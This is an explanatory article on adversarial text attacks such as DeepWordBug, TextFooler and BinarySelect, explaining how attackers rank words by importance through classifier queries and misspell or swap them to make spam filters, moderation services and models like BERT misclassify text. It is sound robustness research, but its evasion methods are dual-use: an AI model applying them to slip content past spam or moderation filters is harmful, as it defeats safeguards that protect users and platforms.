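# Text attacks that rank words by importance and misspell them, and why their output often reads unnaturally

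## Text classifiers, query access and what counts as an adversarial text

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters separate spam from legitimate mail, sentiment classifiers separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and moderation systems pick out threats or harassment. An adversarial attack on a classifier alters a text so that the program misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly.

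Some attacks estimate which words a classifier's prediction depends on most and then misspell those words. The standard example is DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) tested on news articles, product reviews and email in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. In one email, the attack changed "the east texas gas system" to "the east texma gsa ststem", and a spam filter that had passed the original blocked the altered version. Most readers can work out what the sender meant, but few would take the text for ordinary writing. Whether that matters depends on what a successful attack has to achieve.

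### What a classifier returns and what an attacker can see

A typical classifier computes a probability or similar score for every possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. Some services show users only the prediction, and others also show the scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives a sample result for a still from a war film, with a violence score of 0.86 flagged "true" and a graphic-violence score of 0.38 flagged "false".

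Scores are very useful to an attacker. Suppose a small edit lowers a text's score from 0.86 to 0.70, but the text is still flagged. An attacker who sees the score can tell that the edit helped and build on it, but couldn't tell this from the flag alone.

Researchers therefore sort attacks by what the attacker can observe. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and works by submitting queries. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker gets confidence scores, and decision-based (or label-only) attacks, where the attacker gets only the final label. Papers on text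 attacks, such as *PivotAttack* (2026), call these two settings "soft-label" and "hard-label".

Gao and colleagues correctly call DeepWordBug black-box, but it is more specifically score-based. It ranks words by differences between the classifier's output scores, so it can't run on labels alone.

An attacker may not have access to those scores. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued for label-only attacks on the grounds that deployed systems rarely give scores out. That seems right for an email filter, since a spammer can at best find out whether a message reached the inbox. It is less true of moderation services, since OpenAI's returns scores and is free. Gao and colleagues also had a moderation service in mind, Google's Perspective API, which rates comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition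 Period* that the API will stay in service only until December 31, 2026.

Researchers are now actively studying label-only attacks on text. *LBA* (2026) examines label-only attacks limited to few queries. Its baselines still include two older score-based attacks, which had to be given access to the confidence scores.

An attacker who can't query the target may attack a different model and hope that the resulting texts also fool the target. Gao and colleagues tried this with several recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Texts built to fool one network typically cut the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

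### Words, characters and subwords

A neural network takes numbers as input, so software cuts the text into units, called tokens, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. The effect of a misspelling depends heavily on the choice of unit.

When Gao and colleagues wrote, models usually took whole words as their units. A word-based model has a fixed dictionary and replaces every word outside it, including nearly every misspelling, with the same placeholder, the unknown token. Other models of the time used single characters and needed no dictionary. Most current models use subwords. They keep a common word whole but split a rare or misspelt one into fragments, so "herat", a misspelling of "heart", might become "her" and "at". This is why *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes character-level attacks as a way of disrupting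 tokenization.

### The definition from images, and why it fails for text

The idea of an adversarial example in its modern form comes from image recognition. Gao and colleagues give the usual definition, in which an altered image x′ is adversarial if

x′ = x + Δx, with ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x).

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, Δx is the change, and F is the classifier. The size of the change is ‖Δx‖ₚ, and ε is the largest size allowed. Depending on p, the size can be the biggest change to any single pixel (p = ∞), the straight-line distance between the two images (p = 2) or the number of values changed (p = 0). An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t replaces the last condition with F(x′) = t. If ε is small enough, nobody can see the change, so the correct label is clearly still the same.

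Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change it by tiny numerical amounts, as is possible with an image. A pixel can go from 120 to 121, but no letter lies a hundredth of the way from "a" to "b". An attacker can shift a word's vector instead, but the new vector usually matches no word, so the attacker must use the nearest word that exists. That word can be a bad substitute. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that near neighbours in ordinary word vectors include opposites such as "east" and "west".

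In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) applied a standard gradient attack for images to a short description of a motorcycle, which a classifier had correctly placed under "Means of Transportation". The label changed to "Company", but the text became unreadable. Restricting the attack to the few characters with the largest gradients still produced text that looked plainly tampered with.

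The other obstacle is that readers can see the change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. This holds for ordinary misspellings, but Roth and colleagues describe an attack that changes the text's encoding and not its appearance, by inserting invisible characters or swapping letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. A small edit can also change the meaning, as when one letter turns "not guilty" into "now guilty".

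Gao and colleagues measured change as edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They were less consistent about whether readers could notice the changes. They set out to make changes that readers would not perceive, but later granted that some people might call them perceptible. They replied that readers still understand the altered text to mean the same as the original. They also appealed to the image definition, which they had earlier said could not apply directly to text. Being imperceptible and keeping the meaning are different requirements, and a misspelt word can easily meet one without the other.

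### Fooling the model under constraints

Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model and meets a set of constraints, and they no longer require it to be indistinguishable from the original. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test that compares the altered text with the original. They sort the constraints into four categories and illustrate them with ways of spoiling Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

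| Constraint | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The changes bring in no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

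The "gonna" version keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader who knows the line is Shakespeare's will suspect that someone has altered it.

The semantics constraint is mainly meant to ensure that the original label still fits the altered text. It usually does, but Morris and colleagues point out that if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Overlap is the easiest of the four constraints to check by machine, and can be enforced with a maximum edit distance, for example.

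The constraints on an adversarial text depend on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs it to be grammatical. A pirated PDF doesn't need to look untouched, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't care. The setting also affects what looks suspicious, since a sentence that would pass in a kindergartner's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

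Morris and colleagues group DeepWordBug with other misspelling attacks. In their view, these attacks are meant to preserve meaning, keep the edit distance small and avoid suspicion, but not to be grammatical. Meaning survives as long as readers can correct the misspellings, and the text may avoid suspicion if it contains few of them. Both conditions depend on readers, so a limit on edit distance isn't enough to show that an attack meets them.

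### The parts of an attack and the measures of success

It helps to take an attack apart. TextAttack, an open-source library whose creators include several of the same researchers, builds every attack from four components:

- a goal function, which tests whether the attack has achieved what the attacker wants;
- constraints, which rule out unacceptable alterations;
- a transformation, which generates candidate alterations;
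- a search method, which determines the order in which the attack tries them.

The table shows how the library breaks down DeepWordBug and three other attacks. TextBugger (2018) also misspells words, TextFooler (2019) replaces them with near-synonyms, and HotFlip (2017) is a white-box attack, shown here in its word-swapping version. The goal can be any wrong label for all four attacks, and DeepWordBug can also target a chosen one. "Sentence-encoder similarity" is an automatic proxy for shared meaning. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

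| Attack | Constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Edit distance | Insert, delete, substitute or swap letters | Most important words first |
| TextBugger | Sentence-encoder similarity | Insert, delete, substitute or swap letters | Most important words first |
| TextFooler | Word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | Replace a word with a near-synonym | Most important words first |
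| HotFlip | Word-vector similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Replace a word, guided by gradients | Several partial solutions in parallel |

In this form, DeepWordBug and TextBugger make the same edits in the same kind of order but differ in their constraints. Roth and colleagues find that many attacks across the field likewise differ from one another in a single component. They also explain that constraints are necessary because letting the attacker replace a token with anything is the most effective way to change the prediction, but very probably ruins both the grammar and the meaning.

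Two numbers measure how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that the classifier gets wrong. After-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 texts and an attack succeeds on 600 of those 900, the success rate is 67% and the after-attack accuracy is 30%.

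Gao and colleagues report how far their attack lowers a classifier's accuracy. With one of their ranking methods, the accuracy of a word-based recurrent network on AG's News, a dataset with four news topics, fell from 90.5% to 24.8%, about the same as random guessing. They list this as a decrease of 72.6% because they divide the drop of 65.7 percentage points by the starting accuracy. The average decrease of 68% in their abstract is also relative. A relative decrease is close to a success rate, but may differ slightly because an attack can accidentally correct some texts that the classifier originally got wrong.

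Neither number is very informative without the attack's constraints. Looser constraints let more altered texts count as successes, so an attack can appear to improve when only its constraints have changed. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

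### From spam filters to DeepWordBug

Spammers were already using misspellings such as "vi@gra" to get past filters when *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied a related trick, padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Attackers who could not test their messages needed 112 extra words to get half of the blocked spam past one type of filter and 149 for another. Attackers who could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them needed only 29 and 9, but used more than 60,000 queries. Gao and colleagues later noted that a message with enough innocent words added may no longer be spam, in which case the filter is right to let it through. After the discovery in 2013 that tiny pixel changes could mislead image classifiers, researchers began using gradients to attack text classifiers. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent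 Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) picked words at random and used gradients to choose the replacements. The white-box method of Liang and colleagues used gradients to find the important parts of a text, as did *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017), whose edits drew on hand-made lists of synonyms and typos. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, so DeepWordBug (2018) used queries instead, ranking words by how much the classifier's score differs with and without each one.

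## Scoring how much each word matters to the classifier

DeepWordBug first gives every word in a text an importance score, which estimates how much the word contributes to the classifier's prediction. It then misspells the words in order from highest score to lowest until it reaches the maximum edit distance the attacker allows.

### DeepWordBug's four scores

A text consists of the words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and P is the probability the classifier gives to the label it chose for the original text. Gao and colleagues proposed four ways to score a word xᵢ.

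The Replace-1 Score swaps the word for the unknown token, written u here, and leaves the rest of the text alone:

Replace-1(xᵢ) = P(x₁, …, xₙ) − P(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, u, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

A large positive score means that the classifier becomes much less sure of its label without the word. An attacker who can submit only ordinary text can get the same effect as the unknown token by replacing the word with any string of letters outside the classifier's dictionary. A word-based classifier usually converts a misspelt word to the unknown token anyway, so the Replace-1 score measures exactly what misspelling that one word would do.

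The Temporal Head Score uses only the start of the text. It compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it:

Head(xᵢ) = P(x₁, …, xᵢ) − P(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This follows the reading order of a recurrent network but ignores everything that comes after the word, so Gao and colleagues added a Temporal Tail Score that works from the other end:

Tail(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − P(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

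The Combined Score is a weighted sum, in which λ sets the weight of the Tail score:

Combined(xᵢ) = Head(xᵢ) + λ · Tail(xᵢ)

Replace-1 takes n + 1 queries, one for the original text and one for each word. Head and Tail also take n + 1 each, including one for the empty text, which Head uses to score the first word and Tail uses to score the last. Combined takes 2n, because its Head and Tail scores share the queries for the full text and the empty text. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the Head scores in a single pass. That would require reading the network's output after every word, which isn't possible with a service that returns only one set of scores per text. It also wouldn't work for the bidirectional network they attacked, because half of that network processes the text from the end.

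### Deletion and label flips

Many later attacks simply delete the word. The deletion score, also called leave-one-out, again takes n + 1 queries and needs no unknown token, which is convenient against subword models. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used it for TextFooler, with a separate rule for words whose deletion changes the predicted label. Write X for the text, X∖xᵢ for the text without the word, and y for the original label. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the score is the ordinary drop in probability:

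Deletion(xᵢ) = P_y(X) − P_y(X∖xᵢ)

If the label changes from y to z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of z:

Deletion(xᵢ) = [P_y(X) − P_y(X∖xᵢ)] + [P_z(X∖xᵢ) − P_z(X)]

With only two labels, whatever y loses z gains, so the extra term doubles the score. A word whose deletion lowers y from 0.95 to 0.51 scores 0.44. If the deletion lowers y to 0.40, the label flips and the score jumps to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. This pushes words that can flip the label on their own towards the top of the list. (Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, reprint the rule with the terms of the second bracket in reverse order. This must be a slip, since every label-flipping word would then score zero with two labels.)

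### A worked example

Gao and colleagues illustrate their scores with the review "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probabilities here are invented, and λ is 1.

| Score | "favorite" | "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 |
| Temporal Head | 0.93 − 0.55 = 0.38 | 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 |
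| Temporal Tail | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 |
| Combined | 0.38 + 0.40 = 0.78 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |
| Deletion | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 |

For "favorite", the Head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the Tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". All five scores rank "favorite" above "definitely", so the attack would misspell "favorite" first. Scoring all six words takes 12 queries with the Combined score and 7 with each of the others.

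### The 2018 test of the ranking

Gao and colleagues tested their scores on eight datasets: news topics, encyclopedia categories, Yahoo! questions, four sets of Amazon and Yelp reviews, and spam and ordinary email from Enron. They attacked a word-based LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and a character-based convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the text. Against the CNN, the attack scored and changed single characters instead of words. The edit budget was 30 for both models. For comparison, they also chose targets at random and by gradient size, which requires white-box access.

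The table gives the mean relative loss of accuracy over the eight datasets.

| How the attack chose its targets | Word-based LSTM | Character-based CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Gradient | 16.46% as printed, about 21% if corrected | 22.06% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Temporal Head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Temporal Tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |

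The gradient result for the LSTM is inconsistent. On AG's News, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative drop of 46%, but the paper lists the drop as 10.13%, the same number as for the next dataset. If the accuracies are right, the mean drop is about 21%. Even then, the gradient does far worse than the query-based scores on the LSTM.

Tail had the best average on the LSTM, but Tail and Combined each did the most damage on four of the eight datasets. Tail may have beaten Replace-1 because Replace-1 measures the exact effect of only one misspelling at a time, and this attack makes up to 30.

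On the CNN, Replace-1 was clearly the best of the four. Head did no better than random choice, which is an exception to Gao and colleagues' conclusion that their scores largely outperform the baselines on both classifiers. Head probably did poorly because a convolutional network doesn't build up its prediction in reading order, so the start of a text is a poor guide to how it handles the whole.

The random baseline on the LSTM looks too weak. Texts in AG's News average about 41 words, so 30 one-letter edits to different words would alter about three-quarters of a typical text, whatever their order. Yet random edits lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while edits in Tail order lowered it to 21.3%. The random attack may have changed fewer words than the ranked ones did. Whatever the reason, the gap between 7% and 68% probably overstates the value of the ranking.

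### How much the order matters

Jin and colleagues ran a more controlled test with their synonym attack, TextFooler. They attacked BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, and changed the same share of words whether they chose them by importance or at random. On short film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with ranked changes, but only to 68.3% with random ones. On news articles, it fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with ranked changes and to 80.8% with random ones.

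*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that seems to contradict this. The researchers attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, using synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and let each attack run until it succeeded or had tried every word. Attacks that ranked words by replacing them with the unknown token succeeded on 55.3% of the reviews. Attacks in random order succeeded on 53.9%, with about half as many queries (118 versus 232).

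The two experiments differ in whether they limit the number of changes. Without a limit, an attack that starts with unimportant words can still succeed by going on to change the important ones, but it alters more of the text. On the reviews that every search method managed to attack, random order changed 11.2% of the words and ranked order changed 9.0%. Ranking can also affect the success rate. With replacements from another database, HowNet, ranked attacks succeeded on 92.3% of the reviews and random ones on 72.3%.

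Yoo and colleagues found little difference between deleting a word and replacing it with the unknown token. PWWS, a 2019 attack, uses a more elaborate score that multiplies the drop caused by the unknown token by the largest gain from any allowed replacement. This raised the success rate with WordNet synonyms to 58.2%, but required 395 queries because the attacker has to try the replacements for every word before ranking them.

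### What one-word scores miss

Accurate scores for single words can still mislead an attacker who plans to change several. Suppose a classifier gives a review that calls a meal both "excellent" and "wonderful" a 0.97 probability of being positive (the numbers are again invented). Replacing either word alone lowers the probability only to 0.95, because the other word remains, so each word scores 0.02. Replacing both lowers it to 0.40, which changes the label. Replace-1 and deletion rank both words near the bottom because they test each word separately.

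Head and Tail partly avoid this problem. When Head scores "excellent", the text so far contains no other praise, so the word gets full credit. Tail likewise gives full credit to "wonderful". This may help explain why Tail did well in 2018, although Head has the same advantage and did worse.

Words can also change each other's effect. Suppose the classifier gives "The food was not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Replacing "not" lowers the probability to 0.10, and replacing "bad" lowers it to 0.45, so the words score 0.70 and 0.35 and both look like good targets. But once "not" is gone, "bad" is the word that makes the review negative. Replacing it as well might raise the probability to 0.55, which would undo the attack. The 2018 version of DeepWordBug could make this mistake because it ranks the words once, then makes all its allowed edits without checking the prediction between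 them.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how quickly a word's importance score can change as other words are removed. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word from a text and scored the remaining words again. One text was a question for a system that finds answers in a paragraph: "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" At one step, "advertisement" was the most important word left. When they then removed "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important.

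An attack can account for interactions between words by searching again after every change, as Charmer, a later character-level attack, does. Yoo and colleagues compared this with ranking once for synonym attacks. If a text has W words with T possible replacements each, ranking once takes on the order of W × T queries, and searching again after every change takes on the order of W² × T. On the Yelp reviews, the repeated search raised the success rate from 55.3% to 63.2% and changed about half as many words (4.8% instead of 9.0%), but it took 1,480 queries instead of 232.

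Another weakness of the scores is that they depend on texts unlike any the classifier saw in training. Deletion leaves a gap in the sentence, and Head and Tail cut it off in the middle, so a change in the output may reflect the loss of the word or just the oddness of what remains. Neural networks can also be very confident about odd inputs. When Feng and colleagues shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", the system still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, they could cut texts to about two words on average without changing the prediction. In the dataset that includes the Tesla question, people scored about 32 out of 100 for answer accuracy on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

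Replacing a word with the unknown token avoids the gap but introduces another bias. In the Enron emails, Gao and colleagues found that 70% of unknown tokens occurred in spam, so the token was evidence of spam. A word in a legitimate email can therefore get a high Replace-1 score partly because the unknown token looks like spam, whatever the original word was. This probably also explains why random misspellings caused a relative loss of accuracy of 30% on Enron, but an average of under 4% on the other seven datasets.

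### Rankings that need fewer queries

Sending many queries takes time and may alert the classifier's owner. How many queries a more efficient ranking can save depends on the attack. The 2018 version of DeepWordBug makes all its queries while ranking, because it picks its misspellings without testing them. TextFooler used an average of 1,134 queries per text against BERT on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that average 215 words. Ranking accounts for only about 215 of those queries, and most of the rest test synonyms. BufferSearch therefore keeps the ranking unchanged and skips synonyms that worked poorly in earlier attacks. Lv and colleagues report that this saves 32.6% of queries on average.

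*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the target classifier. It trains a separate network to pick out the words that best predict the label, using a dataset similar to the target's. To attack a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, for example, it trains the network on Yelp reviews. The average number of queries fell from TextFooler's 980.5 to 873.5, with about the same effect on accuracy. The saving of 107 queries is only half the number of words in an average review, partly because its ranking was less accurate than TextFooler's, so the attack had to change 22 words on average instead of 18.7. On film reviews of about 20 words, it saved no queries against BERT.

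BinarySelect still queries the target but tests large blocks of text before single words. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, remove each half of the text in turn and keep the half whose removal lowers the probability more. They repeat this on the half they kept until one word is left, which takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries. The method stores the results, so the search for the next word can start partway through the splits. On IMDB, it found its first word in 17.2 queries on average, while scoring every word took 230.6. Finding ten words took 57 queries.

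However, on 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word with the highest deletion score was not among the first ten that BinarySelect found. Redundant words may be one cause, because if each half of a review contains some praise, removing either half may change the classifier's score little. Ghosh and Rusert then used BinarySelect in a synonym attack on BERT that could change at most 15 words per text.

| Dataset | Queries, every word scored | Queries, BinarySelect | After-attack accuracy, every word scored | After-attack accuracy, BinarySelect |
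|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| AG's News | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

A higher after-attack accuracy means a weaker attack, so BinarySelect saved queries on IMDB but weakened the attack considerably. On the short texts of AG's News, it saved no queries. The method did better in an attack that replaced up to five characters with look-alikes, against a classifier that works on single characters. Queries fell from 108 to 31, and after-attack accuracy rose from 47.8% to 56.0%. If the attack has to change most of the text, BinarySelect can use more queries than scoring every word, since it has to score blocks as well as words.

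*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its Hybrid Select keeps splitting the text into smaller blocks until one is shorter than a set share of the text, usually 10%, and then scores every word in that block. One version makes its first cuts between sentences. Dynamic Select chooses the number of blocks based on the text's length and on trials with separate examples. The paper reports savings of up to 25.82%. Its example is a fall from 484 to 362 queries on IMDB, against a small relative of BERT, but 484 is the count for BinarySelect. Scoring every word took 425 queries, so the saving over that ordinary method is 15%. Both attacks succeeded on 98–99% of the texts, but the one that used fewer queries changed 9% of the words instead of 7%.

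The reduction in queries varied a lot between models. Against GPT-2, the sentence version cut the number of queries on IMDB from 593 to 428. Against Llama 3, the newest model in the test, the best combination needed 415 queries, compared with 430 for ordinary scoring. On Yelp reviews, ordinary scoring needed the fewest queries against GPT-2.

### The words a reader needs

The words that matter most to a classifier often matter to readers too. "Favorite" makes the restaurant review positive for both. Feng and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that the words picked out by leave-one-out closely match human perception. Ghosh and Rusert caution that classifiers don't always rely on the words that people would choose. Feng and colleagues also report an exception from their own experiments, in which "Broncos" scored lowest of all the words in the question "Where did the Broncos practice for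 the Super Bowl?", although nobody could answer the question without it.

When the classifier and the reader depend on the same words, an attack that follows the ranking damages the words the reader needs most. In a spam email about refinancing, DeepWordBug changed "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands", and the filter's spam score fell from 1.00 to 0.14. "Thousands" is the size of the promised savings. Misspelling "if" or "you" instead would have left the offer easier to read, but the filter would probably still have caught the email.

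A word can score low and still matter to the reader. The email about the east Texas gas system asks whether the recipient has an "objection" to "mapping" the system to a particular price curve. Neither word was in the filter's dictionary, so the filter already received the unknown token in place of each. Their Replace-1 scores are therefore zero, and an attacker gains nothing by misspelling them. DeepWordBug misspelt 14 other words in that email, among them "you", "to" and "the". TextFooler would have left such common words alone, because it drops them from the list after ranking. Jin and colleagues added this step to protect the grammar, but it also concentrates the changes on the words that carry the content.

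## Character edits and why a misspelling changes the prediction

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug misspells those at the top of the list. Gao and colleagues gave it four possible edits. It can swap two neighbouring letters, substitute a random letter for an existing one, delete a letter or insert a random one. They illustrate the edits with three words:

| Original | Swap | Substitution | Deletion | Insertion |
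|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Taem | Texm | Tem | Tezam |
| Artist | Artsit | Arxist | Artst | Articst |
| Computer | Comptuer | Computnr | Compter | Comnputer |

Comparing different misspellings of a word does little to improve an attack on a word-based classifier, because almost all of them have the same effect.

### From misspelling to unknown token

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart", with "heart" changed to "herat". A word-based classifier handles the altered sentence in four steps:

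1. Software splits the text into words and looks each one up in the classifier's dictionary, which assigns every word a number.
2. "Herat" has no entry, so it gets the number of the unknown token.
3. Each number selects a vector. The vector for "heart" reflects the contexts in which that word appeared during training. The vector for the unknown token reflects a jumble of rare words, names and typos.
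4. The network computes its prediction from the vectors alone.

The letters are gone after the second step, so "Herat", "hxart" and "qqqqq" all produce exactly the same input. The network cannot detect that the missing word looked like "heart", but a reader still sees the letters and can usually guess the word.

### When the edit makes another word

A misspelling becomes the unknown token only if it isn't in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that an edit might produce another real word, but thought this very unlikely. There are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, possible strings of seven letters, and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. Even if all of those words had seven letters, a random string would match one of them only about once in 160,000 tries.

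A misspelt word is more likely than a random string to be another real word, because it is one edit away from a real word and real words often resemble each other. Of the 200 ways to substitute one letter in "computer", three give "commuter", "computed" and "computes". That is 1.5%, which is low but far above the one in 160,000 for a random string.

Misspelling a short word is much more likely to produce another real word. Of the 100 possible substitutions in "team", at least 11 give real words: beam, ream, seam, teem, term, tram, teak, teal, tear, teas and teat. Deleting the last letter gives "tea". For "cat", at least 18 of the 75 substitutions, about a quarter, give common words. Even "herat" is a doubtful example of a non-word, since Herat is a city in Afghanistan and a news classifier might well have it in its dictionary.

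For swaps, Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, that become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from" or "except" and "expect". Only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words did, or roughly 0.12%. However, these words occur 1,828 times each on average, so they account for about 2.5 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million words, or about 2.5% of running text. A single swap of neighbouring letters would produce fewer matches, because it reaches only some of the possible orders.

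About 44% of the words in the corpus have fewer than four letters. These have no pair of inner letters to swap, so a swap has to move the first or last letter, as in "hte" and "yuo".

When an edit produces another word in the dictionary, the classifier receives that word's vector instead of the unknown token. The edit may then have little effect, as when "computer" becomes "computes", or it may mislead the reader as well as the classifier. Such edits are probably uncommon among the words DeepWordBug attacks, because words that decide a topic tend to be long, and long words are less likely to turn into other words. But short words such as "not", "bad" and "war" can also be decisive.

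### The evidence from 2018

If misspellings work by making words unknown, the type of misspelling should hardly matter. Gao and colleagues' results fit this well. Before the attack, one of their word-based networks classified 88.45% of texts correctly. The table shows its accuracy after each type of edit.

| Edit to each attacked word | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Swap | 14.77% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% |
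| Delete one letter | 14.06% |
| Insert one letter | 12.28% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% |

Changing a second letter made almost no difference, presumably because the first change had already made the word unknown. Swaps did slightly worse than the other edits, probably because each one uses twice as much of the edit budget.

Gao and colleagues trained four networks with dictionaries of between 5,000 and 20,000 words, and the size of the dictionary also made little difference to how well the attack worked. This makes sense, since a larger dictionary adds real words but few misspellings.

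On the Enron emails, 90% of the successful attacks produced a wrong label with a probability above 0.9. If the misspellings had only erased important words, the classifier's predictions should have been less certain. The unknown tokens that replaced those words may also have pushed predictions toward spam, since most unknown tokens in the Enron data came from spam.

Gao and colleagues concluded that this made the attack better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate. When they measured the classes in a dataset separately, accuracy fell to 20% on one class but only to 60% on the other, and they suggested the same bias as a possible cause. The bias works against spammers, because misspelling "thousands" hides a suspicious word from the filter but replaces it with a token that is itself somewhat suspicious. Part of the attack's success on Enron therefore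 comes from getting legitimate mail blocked, which a spammer has no reason to want.

The unknown token can't explain every changed prediction, because misspellings also fooled Gao and colleagues' character-based network, which had no dictionary of words. It lost almost half its accuracy under the best ranking method. In one news story about a Saudi trial, the attack replaced a letter in "could" and another in "reform" with spaces, giving "co ld" and "ref rm". The predicted label changed from "World" (probability 0.82) to "Sci/Tech" (0.81). The network received nearly all of the original letters, but it evidently hadn't learned to treat "ref rm" as a form of "reform".

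### Fragments instead of a blank

Subword models rarely need an unknown token. Their vocabularies come from large samples of text, so they can include common misspellings. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web pages may have an entry for "teh". The tokenizer splits rarer misspellings into smaller pieces.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". These two tokens give the model more information about the spelling than an unknown token would, but they are misleading because "you" is unrelated to "young".

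A misspelling of this kind splits a word in an unfamiliar way and puts wrong letters into the pieces. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unfamiliar splitting alone by feeding correctly spelt arithmetic problems to language models one character at a time.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
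| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Only the large models coped well with the splitting. This fits earlier research, reviewed in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), suggesting that language models learn to assemble fragments into something like an internal vocabulary of whole words.

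When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character of each problem, Qwen3-30B still solved 57.5% of the problems. When they inserted a visible "A" instead, it solved only 3.2%, fewer than when they inserted two "A"s in each place. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter to form an unrelated token. When they forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, one "A" no longer did more harm than two. This is far more noise than DeepWordBug adds, but it suggests that tokens unrelated to the original text do more harm than small pieces of it.

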